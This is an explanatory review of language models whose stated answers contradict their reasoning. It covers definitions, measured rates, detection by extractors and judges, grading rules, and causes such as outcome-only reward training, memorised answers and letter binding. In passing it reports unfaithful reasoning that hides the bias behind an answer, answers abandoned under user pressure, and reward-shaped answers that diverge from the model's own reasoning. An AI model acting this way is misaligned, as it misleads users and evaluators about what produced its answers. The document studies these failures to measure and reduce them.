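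A response contradicts itself if someone who read only the reasoning would expect a different final answer. For example, a response might argue for Africa and then end with "Answer: A. Europe". A reader can identify the contradiction from the text alone, without knowing how the model works or which answer is correct.

### Telling it apart from similar cases

To apply the definition, a reader covers the final answer, reads the reasoning to the end, notes the answer it leads to, and compares that with the stated one. The table shows this comparison for six cases. The banana and film examples come from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), the pen example is invented, and the rest come from Molfese and colleagues.

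| Case | What the model writes | Expected answer | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Most Venus figurines come from Europe. "Answer: B. Africa" | A. Europe | B. Africa |
| Label slip | "Answer: C. bank", although "bank" is option B | Bank | Bank, with the wrong letter |
| Several answers | It calls each of four statements about a function the correct answer | Unclear | All four |
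| Explained change of mind | "Twelve pens cost €24, so D. But €2 buys three pens, so they cost €8. Final answer: B" | B | B |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | It writes y = 2y for the bananas in a basket, then uses y = 2 × 70 without comment | 310 | 310 |
| Unfaithfulness | It answers yes to a question comparing two films' release dates, and yes again when the question swaps the films | Yes | Yes, both times |

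Only the Venus response strictly contradicts itself. In the label slip, the model's choice is clear and only the letter is wrong. The response about the function has no single stated answer to contradict, and whether it is marked right depends on the extractor. The patterns used by Molfese and colleagues keep the first match, so they would return A and mark the response right, since statement A is true. A rule that takes the last match, like that of Artificial Analysis, would return D and mark it wrong.

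In some responses, the reasoning rules out the stated answer without settling on another. One model had to name the capital city that lies outside its country's central core. It placed Cairo inside the core, then answered Cairo. This also counts as self-contradiction, since someone reading the reasoning would not have expected that answer.

Reasoning can also contradict itself partway through and still match the stated answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate a seventh-grade student whose wrong answer they supplied. In one problem, a woman buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The model correctly worked out that the package held 10, then added that "the package size was 10 − 6 = 4", because 4 was the answer it had to reach. Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge". A reader who saw only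 the reasoning would still expect 4, so the contradiction is between two of its steps. Because the model was told to reach a wrong answer, the example isn't evidence that models do this on ordinary test questions.

### Coherent reasoning that hides the cause

Reasoning is unfaithful if it does not show what produced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used prompts with worked examples whose options were reordered so that the right answer was always (A). This influenced the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations did not mention it. When such biases pushed the models towards wrong answers, the models often wrote plausible arguments for those answers, and accuracy on a set of 13 tasks fell by as much as 36%. These responses can pass a test of whether the argument and the answer agree.

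Detecting unfaithfulness therefore requires more than one response. Arcuschin and colleagues compared answers to 7,400 pairs of yes-or-no questions without adding any bias to the prompts. The two questions in each pair made the same comparison in opposite directions, so one answer should be yes and the other no. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode answered yes to one question about two films in all 25 attempts and to the reversed question in 23 of 25, giving different release dates for one of the films. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of pairs met the study's criteria for unfaithfulness, which included a gap of at least 50 percentage points between accuracy on the two questions. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, in which case the reasoning could be faithful but wrong.

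Some of these unfaithful pairs also contain a self-contradiction. In answer flipping, the model gives the same reasoning for both questions but fails to reverse its yes-or-no answer, so one of the answers contradicts its own reasoning. When the researchers read a sample of pairs, they found answer flipping in 38 of 45 (84%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning mode, compared with 3% to 29% from the other models. A high rate of unfaithfulness can therefore come partly from contradictions visible in a single response.

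*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that reasoning models acknowledged a hint in their separate reasoning but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of cases, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. Such an omission may mislead users about where the answer came from, but it isn't a contradiction if the reasoning and the visible answer support the same conclusion.

### An early count with a broad definition

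The first detailed measurements used a much wider definition. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, counted three types of response:

- correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer;
- wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer;
- reasoning with steps that contradict each other.

The questions were short and easy for people. Most asked who a pronoun referred to, as in "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt." One model wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, then concluded that "she" was the cleaner. Two of the three datasets, WinoBias and WinoGender, test whether stereotypes about gender and occupation influence the answer. The third, WinoGrande, tests common sense.

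The researchers tested the models on 50 questions from each dataset and classed 18% to 60% of GPT-3.5's responses as self-contradictory, compared with 24% to 50% of Mistral 7B's and 2% to 12% of Claude 3 Opus's. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In most of the self-contradictory responses, the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. Typically the model assumed its conclusion, for instance by writing that the analyst needed to make a deposit, so "she" referred to the analyst.

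A larger set of annotations makes it possible to remove those cases. The last column of the table counts only cases where the reasoning is correct but the answer is wrong, or where the reasoning contradicts itself. Each row covers 353 WinoBias sentences, in which the correct answer either fits a stereotype or goes against it.

| Model and sentences | All three types | Without flawed reasoning that reached a right answer |
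|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fits the stereotype | 56% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5, against the stereotype | 37% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B, fits the stereotype | 32% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B, against the stereotype | 46% | 32% |

Even the lower rates probably overstate strict self-contradiction, because they include correct reasoning that stopped before pointing to anyone. The model was also prompted to answer first, so it was explaining an answer it had already given, unlike on a test question where it reasons before answering.

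### Rates in newer models

For Molfese and colleagues, people read small models' responses to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Of the 250 responses with reasoning, 19 had no valid answer for reasons other than reaching the token limit. At most 7.6% could therefore have contradicted themselves, and some of the 19 may have been label slips, refusals or irrelevant text.

Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, examined more capable models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from safety tests, including moral dilemmas and multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each answer followed from the reasoning. It flagged 0% to 26% of responses as inconsistent, depending on the model and test.

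Most of the flagged responses contained little or no reasoning that could contradict the answer. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote only "(B) No". Gemini had the highest flag rate, 26%, on one of the multiple-choice tests, usually because its reasoning was judged insufficient to support the answer. But Google's interface returned only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have been more substantial.

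True reversals were much rarer. In one, Gemini was asked at which stage of its development it would have seen a piece of build-system code. According to the summary of its reasoning, it first favored pretraining, then reconsidered and thought the question pointed towards an evaluation. It still answered "(D)", pretraining. Even this case is uncertain, since the summary may have left out a final change of mind. Another flagged response looks like a false alarm. gpt-oss-120b ended its reasoning with a plan to refuse briefly, and then did so. Opus objected that the refusal left out the general ethical guidance the model had also considered.

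Models trained only for correct answers can contradict themselves more often. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models to answer questions about images, rewarding the right answer and the right format but not the reasoning. GPT-5 then compared the conclusion of each model's reasoning with its stated answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two differed in 8% to 16% of responses across five tests.

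These rates also include responses in which GPT-5 could not find a conclusion or an answer. That probably explains why the smallest model reached 100% on one set of visual puzzles. The paper also reports conflicting figures for the 7B model on MathVision, a mathematics test. One table gives an inconsistency rate of 15.8%, while the categories in another add up to 60.7%. The two tables nearly agree on the puzzles, at 16.3% and 16.5%.

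Pressure from a user can lead a model to state a wrong answer even when its reasoning is right. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) challenged Qwen3-32B's answers up to eight times without offering new evidence. One question asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the challenge "Are you sure?", the model's reasoning again reached the correct answer, C, but its reply gave D.

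When challenged on its answers to 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 67. In about half of those cases, its reasoning still supported the right answer when the model first switched. With reasoning mode off, that share fell to 13%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the share was 50% with reasoning mode on and 15% with it off. The share on school-level arithmetic was lower, at 32%, but only 25 answers changed there. These percentages don't measure how often a model contradicts itself when nobody challenges it.

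Giving several answers can be much more common than reversing one. In *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a larger model's solutions. They trained a second version with their own method and compared the two on problems both had answered correctly. The first version gave more than one distinct final answer in 75% of its responses on MATH and 59% on the harder OlympiadBench. It often kept writing after it had answered. The second version never gave more than one. The grader had marked all of these responses correct, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

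### Whether software notices

Extractors designed to reject invalid responses miss almost all contradictions. Molfese and colleagues tested this with MMLU-Adversarial, which contains 1,000 responses whose reasoning contradicts the final answer and 1,000 that argue for several answers. An extractor should return "No valid answer" for all of them. To create the contradictions, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash replace the final answer in real responses with one the reasoning did not support, then checked the results by hand.

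| Extractor | Contradictions flagged | Several answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| xFinder, Llama | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| xFinder, Qwen | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Artificial contradictions may differ from those that models produce themselves, but they should not be unusually hard to detect, because the original reasoning supported another answer. xFinder more likely returns the stated letter because it learned to find a stated answer, not to check whether the reasoning supports it. This is a failure only if the evaluator wants to exclude contradictory responses.

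General models do better when a prompt tells them what to look for. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 search GPT-3.5's responses for their three types of problem. They scored GPT-4 by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are real cases with the share of real cases flagged. It scored 25.3% when it gave a plain yes or no and 52.2% when it checked for specific fallacies. Four computer science students scored 66.7% on a sample of 150 responses. Their modest score suggests that the task was hard partly because the broad definition required them to judge the quality of the reasoning. People reading responses for Molfese and colleagues had a simpler task and almost always agreed.

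Liu and colleagues also tried a version of the covered-answer test. They removed the conclusion from the reasoning, had a model answer from what remained, and flagged any change of answer. On the anti-stereotype sentences, this test scored 20.8% for GPT-3.5's responses and 58.4% for Mistral's, slightly above the 54.3% for the fallacy check. The difference makes sense because most of GPT-3.5's cases were bad arguments that still supported the stated answer, which this test should not flag, while Mistral had many more mismatches between reasoning and answer.

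A strong model can be a poor reader for this test because it tends to solve the problem itself. Ikram and colleagues gave models flawed student reasoning with the answer removed and told them to continue it without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%. A small Llama model trained for the task reached the student's answer in 70.2%. A reader that corrects the reasoning can report a contradiction when flawed reasoning is followed by the wrong answer it supports, and can miss one when flawed reasoning is followed by the right answer.

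One way to reduce this risk is to hide the question from the judge. Li and colleagues gave their judge only the reasoning and the valid answer letters, and let it answer that the reasoning reached no clear conclusion. They had GPT-4o check 100 of the cases in which the judge had found right reasoning and a wrong answer. GPT-4o found the same conclusion as the judge in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different one in 1.

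Comparing wording is unlikely to detect reasoning that contradicts the stated answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when models gave opposite answers to the same question, their reasoning was almost as similar as when the answers matched. A single word can reverse what an argument supports, so a detector has to work out which answer the reasoning leads to.

Santano's detector, Claude Opus 4.6 with detailed instructions, reached an F1 of 82% on 60 responses, many of them edited to contain a specific flaw. It detected most reversals but none of the five responses whose reasoning went in incompatible directions. It raised no false alarms on the 15 clearly consistent responses, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%. At that rate, false alarms could easily outnumber true contradictions where those are rare.

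### Which answer should get the mark

Graders normally score the stated answer because the prompt specifies where it goes, software can find it without interpreting an argument, and a user who skips the reasoning will act on it. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, the stated answer was also correct more often than the reasoning when the two disagreed.

In their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the visual puzzles, the reasoning and the stated answer agreed and were right in 62.6% of responses. In another 12.9%, the stated answer was right but the reasoning did not support it, and in 3.6%, the stated answer was wrong and the reasoning did not support it. Scoring the stated answer therefore gives 75.5% accuracy, while scoring the answer the reasoning supports gives at most 66.2%.

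| Rule | Accuracy on the puzzles |
|---|---|
| Mark the stated answer | 75.5% |
| Mark the argued answer | 62.6% to 66.2% |
| Accept an answer only if the reasoning supports it | 62.6% |

There is a stronger case for grading the argued answer when a test is meant to measure knowledge. The model in the Venus example wrote the correct fact in a full sentence, and marking it wrong hides that. The cases Li and colleagues collected seem to support this, since the reasoning was often right when the stated answer was wrong. But they looked only at points where the stated answer had just become wrong, so the argued answer could not have been less accurate than the stated one.

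Li and colleagues also tried rewriting the final response to match the reasoning whenever the two disagreed. On the general-knowledge questions, 56% of these rewrites did harm and 13% corrected the answer, and final accuracy fell by 2.6 points. They explain that the reasoning also mentioned the user's wrong suggestion, which the rewritten response often adopted. This is a problem for automatic repair more than for grading, because a grader could record the answer the reasoning supported without asking the model to write anything new.

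An evaluator who grades a model on the answer its reasoning supports has to do so for every response. Doing so only when the stated answer is wrong gives the model two chances. On a four-option question, a model that argued for one random option and stated a different one would then be marked right half the time.

A scorer can count a contradictory response as having no valid answer, which avoids choosing between the reasoning and the stated answer. The annotators for Molfese and colleagues did this, on the view that such a response does not commit to one option. *AutoRubric* (2025) measures "strict accuracy" by using a judge to check whether the reasoning leads to the stated answer. This kind of scoring suits a tutoring program, where a student needs the explanation as much as the result. However, it can favor a model that writes no reasoning, since that model can never contradict itself.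 Errors in detecting contradictions would also affect the score.

For most tests, it is reasonable to mark the stated answer, because it is what the model was asked to give and what a user would take away. But the response that labelled all four statements correct has no single stated answer, so any mark other than "no valid answer" would depend on the order of the options.

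## Why the stated answer departs from the reasoning

A model may write that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then pick an option other than "Europe". Researchers have proposed several reasons for this. The model may select an answer before it starts to reason, its training may have rewarded only the final answer, it may have memorized a different answer, or it may match the wrong letter to an option.

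### Settling on an answer before reasoning

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from its internal state before it wrote any reasoning. They used five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Every question had two options. The models judged whether a statement about history contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a sentence about sports was plausible, and whether someone's social behavior was acceptable.

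The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded each model's internal state at the final colon for 500 questions. They averaged the states that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", then subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average to get a direction from "no" to "yes". On 500 new questions, they measured how closely the state at the colon pointed in that direction. The table gives this measure's AUROC for telling later "yes" answers from "no" answers, where chance is 0.5.

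| Task | AUROC, lowest to highest model | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

Prediction was nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning made little difference on average, and weakest on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out deduction answers while they write. But on that task, reasoning helped Gemma 2 9B most, by 24 points, even though its answers were also the easiest to predict.

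Accurately predicting the answer from the model's internal state at the colon does not prove that the model had already decided. If a statement contains an obvious anachronism, that state may reflect the anachronism, and a model that then reasoned carefully would reach the predicted answer anyway.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers took questions the models had originally answered correctly and pushed the internal state along the yes–no direction, away from the correct answer, while the models wrote. This changed more than half of the answers. Equally large pushes in unrelated directions changed fewer, although strong ones often changed close to 50%, the error rate of random guessing between two options. The difference was largest in the larger models.

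The experiment shows that this direction influences the answer. Because the researchers intervened at every token after the prompt, including those of the conclusion, it remains unclear whether the answer was already determined before the reasoning. Changing only the state at the colon would test this more directly.

When steering changed the answer, some responses stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow, as self-contradictory responses do. Others invented facts to support the new answer, so the reasoning and the answer agreed. An answer fixed in advance could therefore produce either a contradiction or a coherent false argument. Cox and colleagues argue that the unsupported conclusions show an influence on the answer that bypasses the written reasoning. But they induced these cases by steering, so the results do not show how many ordinary contradictions arise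 this way. In the one reasoning model they tested, steering rarely changed the answer.

They also suggest why training might favor this behavior. A model that is confident at the start may be right more often if it keeps its first answer than if it follows reasoning that contains a mistake, even though its answer then contradicts its reasoning.

### When the answer takes shape

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found almost no early commitment to an answer on arithmetic. Garcia gave 200 GSM8K word problems to two Qwen 2.5 models, cut off their reasoning after each step, and asked for the answer immediately.

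| Reasoning completed | Qwen 2.5 3B correct | Qwen 2.5 7B correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| One step | 2% | 2% |
| Two steps | 14% | 8% |
| Three steps | 27% | 14% |
| All | 56% | 49% |

After one step, the 3B model could already answer 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right, and the 7B model could answer 4.1%, about four problems in each case.

Both studies used these two Qwen models, so a difference in models cannot explain why the results differ. The difference in tasks can explain much of it. Without reasoning, the models in the first study answered 62% to 90% of the two-option questions correctly, whereas Garcia's models could solve almost none of the arithmetic problems. A model is unlikely to settle on a correct answer before it can compute it.

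Cox and colleagues predicted the final answer whether it was right or wrong, while Garcia counted only correct answers. Garcia's figures would therefore exclude a model that settled on a wrong answer after one step and kept it, even though that model would contradict itself if its later reasoning was correct.

Asking a model for an answer before it finishes reasoning can also produce an answer it had not yet reached. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested two wordings of the request at the same points in the reasoning, and early on the wording affected the answer. When a stopping rule accepted early answers because they agreed with one another, only 27.5% were correct, compared with 85.2% when the models finished reasoning. Agreement among early answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has settled on an answer.

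In other experiments, models committed to a choice partway through the reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) defines commitment as the point after which the model's preferred action no longer changes. Models typically reached this point around the middle, after changing preference six times on average. They reached it 32% of the way through in the shortest quarter of responses and 60% of the way through in the longest quarter. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a model's preferred answer was stable before the model wrote it down, even when that answer was wrong.

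### Copying the last stated answer

Garcia's main experiments test how a model uses reasoning that already includes an answer. The prompt gave a GSM8K problem and a solution that was correct except for its last line, which stated a wrong answer. The model then had to answer the problem.

| Model | Accuracy with a correct last line | Accuracy with a wrong last line | Copied the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
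| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

Larger models copied the wrong answer less often, but the trend looks stronger in the table than it is because some of the smaller models received a more forceful wrong line. With the same version of the prompt, Qwen 2.5 copied the wrong answer in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. With the more forceful line, the 7-billion-parameter model copied it every time, if stray minus signs are ignored.

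When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the last line to a heading above the question, the 7-billion-parameter model's copying rate fell from 59% to 2%. Qwen 2.5 3B also copied a wrong last line added to its own solutions in 69% of cases, about as often as with supplied solutions.

Garcia concludes that when a model reads a finished solution, the stated answer influences it much more than the reasoning does. The results with a correct stated answer are consistent with this, since corrupting the reasoning lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy only from 100% to 95%. But the reasoning had a large effect when the stated answer was wrong. The same model was then right 40% of the time after correct reasoning and 2% after corrupted reasoning.

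These results can explain why a wrong answer persists, but not why it first appears, since Garcia inserted the wrong answer. If a small model finishes sound reasoning with a mistaken "so the answer is C", it will probably repeat C in the answer template. The same tendency could affect Answer Regeneration, since a small model given its own response again may repeat the last answer it stated.

Instruction tuning does not seem to be the main cause. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B copied the wrong answer in 90% of cases, compared with 59% for the instruction-tuned version. Garcia leaves open whether models are completing a familiar format or giving too much weight to recent text.

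### Training that rewards only the final answer

Many developers train reasoning models by having them write several responses to each question and rewarding the ones with the right final answer. A common method, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four of eight responses are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Training then makes every token in the right responses more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, whatever the quality of the reasoning. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) points out that multiple-choice questions make this problem worse, because a model can reason badly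 and still pick the right option by luck.

Three groups have measured how often reasoning and answers disagree at different stages of training. *VIDEOP2R* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to extract an answer from the reasoning, then compared it with the stated answer. It gives the example "the man is on the right side, thus the answer is B. left". *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the reasoning and answer were consistent. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) followed a single training run and used a judge model to compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer.

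| Study and test | Earlier mismatch rate | After training on final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, two video models | Under 5% | At least 16% |
| Huang and colleagues, MathVista | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, MMVU (video questions) | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Jia and colleagues, average of five image tests | 6% at step 60 | 19% at step 140 |

The clearest evidence comes from a training run that Jia and colleagues followed, in which correct answers with inconsistent reasoning became more common as the model trained. Accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, but the share of responses that were both correct and consistent peaked at 51.2% early in training and then fell to 47.4%. In a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, the rate of correct answers with inconsistent reasoning started higher and also rose.

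Huang and colleagues found much smaller increases. When people checked 50 responses per test, the increase was three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU. The starting rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Huang and colleagues started with the Video-R1 model before reinforcement learning, and Jiang and colleagues report rates under 5% for all the models they tested at that stage. The rates are therefore best compared within a study.

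All three studies used models built on Qwen2.5-VL, so they are good evidence that this training can make answers depart from the reasoning in one family of vision-language models. They do not show how large the effect is in text-only reasoning models.

Rewarding lucky guesses cannot be the whole explanation either. On MMVU, Huang and colleagues found that 18.4% of Video-R1's responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a right answer. The reward penalizes the first, more common group. Huang and colleagues suggest that this also discourages the sound reasoning in those responses, which weakens the connection between reasoning and answer. But the penalty should discourage the wrong answers too. The reasoning and answer may diverge simply because nothing rewards their agreement. The balance also varies between tests, since unsupported answers were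 mostly right on the visual puzzles that Cao and colleagues used.

### Rewarding agreement

Huang and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a bonus reward. They shuffle the answer options, show the model its original reasoning again, and ask for another answer. The model earns the full bonus only if it picks the same option both times and both answers are right. This lowered the mismatch rate to 12.5% on MathVista and 17.2% on MMVU, slightly below the rates before reinforcement learning. With the bonus, average accuracy was 63.7% rather than 61.5% on three video tests, and 59.8% rather than 58.3% on two mathematics tests.

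Jia and colleagues have a language model rank the responses that reached the right answer. Each response gets one point for every response ranked below it and half a point for every tie, and the total is divided by the number of other right responses. If there are four right responses, with one ranked first, two tied in the middle and one last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The software then subtracts the average of 0.5 and adds the ordinary reward of 1, which gives 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Responses with a wrong answer still get 0.

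They compared this with two alternatives. One uses a specially trained model to score each reasoning step, and the other uses a judge to score each response separately. The table averages results over five image tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Right but inconsistent | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Reward for the final answer | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
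| With step scores | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With separate judge scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy by 4.6 points but hardly changed the share of responses that were both correct and consistent. Ranking responses raised that share by more than seven points. Jia and colleagues also found that repeated rankings of the same responses gave steadier rewards than repeated separate scores (variance of 0.016 versus 0.026). They think the step scores failed because the model's responses became too different from those the scoring model was trained on.

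Directly rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer may not be necessary. Jiang and colleagues give one reward for describing the video well enough to answer the question and another for the right answer. Their model had a notably lower mismatch rate than the two video models in the earlier table. It also averaged 58.7% on seven tests, versus 56.4% for a version trained with a single reward. When Cao and colleagues added a consistency reward, their model generally earned more reward for correct answers during training. The improvement was larger on visual puzzles than on SAT, another training set, which they attribute to the puzzles depending more on intermediate reasoning.

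The method in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* gives more reward when a line of reasoning leads to fewer different answers. It assumes that correct reasoning always leads to the right option, but in 18.4% of Video-R1's responses the reasoning is correct and the answer is wrong.

A model could also earn a consistency reward by changing its reasoning to fit an answer it reached some other way, which would remove the contradiction but make the reasoning less informative. In the ranking experiment, a language model that cannot see the image supplies the reward, and a language model also measures consistency afterwards, so part of the improvement may be reasoning that such models rate more highly but that is no better. The increase in accuracy is some evidence of a real benefit, because accuracy is measured against the reference answers and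 doesn't depend on a model's rating of the reasoning.

### A memorized answer against a computed one

A model can also reach one answer by reasoning but be drawn towards a different one it learned in training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers.

In the published example, Claude was calculating the area of a triangle. It had the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. It reached 24 several times, but kept writing 48 when stating the result. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and at one point decided to accept 48 and move on. In the end, it derived 24 once more, but gave 48 as its final answer on the next line.

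Anthropic traces this to a faulty reward. The correct answer was 24, but the answer key used in training listed 48, so Claude had earned more reward for writing 48, and the self-contradictory response would have been marked right. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with such errors.

Evidence from inside the model supports this explanation. Anthropic traced the answer 48 to a "say 48" feature, a pattern of internal activity associated with writing that number, which was already active during the problem statement. A second tool, which describes internal states in words, produced "the standard answer is 48". This resembles the early commitment that Cox and colleagues proposed, but here the source of the early answer is known. Anthropic does not report suppressing the feature to see whether Claude would then write 24, so the tracing is weaker evidence of cause than an intervention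 would be.

The Opus 4.6 card gives no rate for thrashing. It estimates that a feature linked to panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, but that feature was also active in many long chains of thought with no sign of distress.

In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts. Thrashing was about 70% less frequent in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. Anthropic does not expect thrashing to be appreciably common in ordinary use of either model.

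In the later card, Anthropic also reports thrashing that faulty answer keys could not explain, such as when Claude repeatedly wrote the wrong variable name in a program. Anthropic now suggests that memorized sequences of any kind can cause the problem. Claude usually recovered and completed the task, but sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list.

Thrashing is far too rare to explain mismatch rates like those in the visual models. However, Anthropic's count covers episodes in which the model flags the wrong word and attempts to correct it. A model could also output a memorized answer without commenting on the conflict, and the count would not include that response.

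### Losing track of the option letters

On a multiple-choice question, a model has to convert its conclusion into a letter, and it can give the wrong letter even when its conclusion is right, as in the earlier example where it answered "C. bank" although "bank" was option B.

To test how strongly models associate their reasoning with an option's letter, Huang and colleagues kept a model's reasoning fixed, shuffled the options, and asked for the answer again. A model that relied on the content would choose the same option under its new letter. The table shows how often the models did so.

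| Training | TempCompass | MMVU | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.9% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
| Reward for the final answer | 10.4% | 49.8% | 25.6% |
| With the shuffling bonus | 17.3% | 74.6% | 29.6% |

The researchers attribute the low rates to an "index-binding effect". The models' reasoning often ends with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)", and when the options are shuffled, the models still choose C, which now labels a different option. Some of the rates are lower than this effect would produce with a random shuffle. Shuffling four options at random leaves any given option in place a quarter of the time, so a model that always repeated its letter would still agree with itself in about 25% of cases. The shuffle may always have moved the chosen option, or some of the second answers may have had other faults.

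The test also creates a conflict absent from ordinary questions. If the fixed reasoning contains "(C)" and the test then reorders the options, a model that repeats C is following the last stated answer, much as Garcia's models did. The results show that models rely on the letter in their reasoning, but do not measure how often models choose the wrong letter when the options keep their order.

Letter binding also cannot explain why reinforcement learning increased mismatches. On MMVU, training on final answers raised agreement after shuffling from 31.4% to 49.8%, but the rate of mismatches between reasoning and answer also rose, from 17.7% to 20.3%. If weaker binding to content had caused the extra mismatches, agreement after shuffling should have fallen.

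Many mismatches on multiple-choice questions are not caused by the model writing the wrong letter for the option it chose. *CLARity* (2025) divides mismatches into three kinds. In over-exclusion, the model rejects every option in its reasoning and then picks one of them anyway. In over-selection, the model finds several options plausible in its reasoning but includes only some of them in its final answer. In a dissociated answer, the model settles on one option in its reasoning and then states an unrelated one. Only a dissociated answer could be a slip between content and letter, and even then the model may have chosen the wrong content.

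Evaluators can separate these possibilities by asking for the option's text as well as its letter. In "C. bank", only the letter is wrong, whereas "B. Africa" after an argument for Europe gets the content wrong too. Contradictions also occur on questions without lettered options, as in the thrashing example, where Claude derived 24 and wrote 48.

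## How unusable answers are counted in accuracy

A self-contradictory response still contains an answer to grade. When the extractor finds no answer, the evaluator has to decide how to count the question, and that decision can change which of two models scores higher.

Suppose a test has N questions, the extractor returns an answer to v of them, and c of those answers are correct. The usable-answer rate is then v/N. Evaluators treat the other N − v questions in five main ways:

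- **Count them as wrong.** Accuracy is c/N.
- **Exclude them.** Accuracy is c/v.
- **Guess.** The software picks one of k options at random, so the expected accuracy is (c + (N − v)/k)/N.
- **Retry.** The model answers the question again, and the evaluator uses the new answer.
- **Use a second extractor.** A language model or a looser pattern searches the same response again.

If retrying or a second extractor adds d correct answers, accuracy becomes (c + d)/N.

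The first two rules are linked by the identity

c/N = (v/N) × (c/v).

When unusable answers count as wrong, accuracy over all questions equals the usable-answer rate multiplied by accuracy on the usable answers. A model can therefore lose points by giving fewer usable answers or by getting a larger share of them wrong. If unusable answers are excluded instead, the score measures only accuracy on the usable answers.

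The table applies the rules to two invented models on 1,000 four-option questions. The extractor finds 900 answers from model A, of which 720 are correct, and 990 from model B, of which 742 are correct.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 72.0% | 74.2% | B |
| Exclude | 80.0% | 74.9% | A |
| Guess | 74.5% | 74.45% | A, by half a question |
| Retry or second extractor | 72.0% to 82.0% | 74.2% to 75.2% | Depends on what they recover |

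Under the guessing rule, the ranking is close to random. A's 100 random answers will typically add 25 correct ones, give or take 4, and that variation is far larger than the expected gap of half a question between the models. An evaluator can avoid this noise by adding the expected number of correct guesses instead of drawing random answers, but the two models would still be practically tied.

### How much the missing answers could matter

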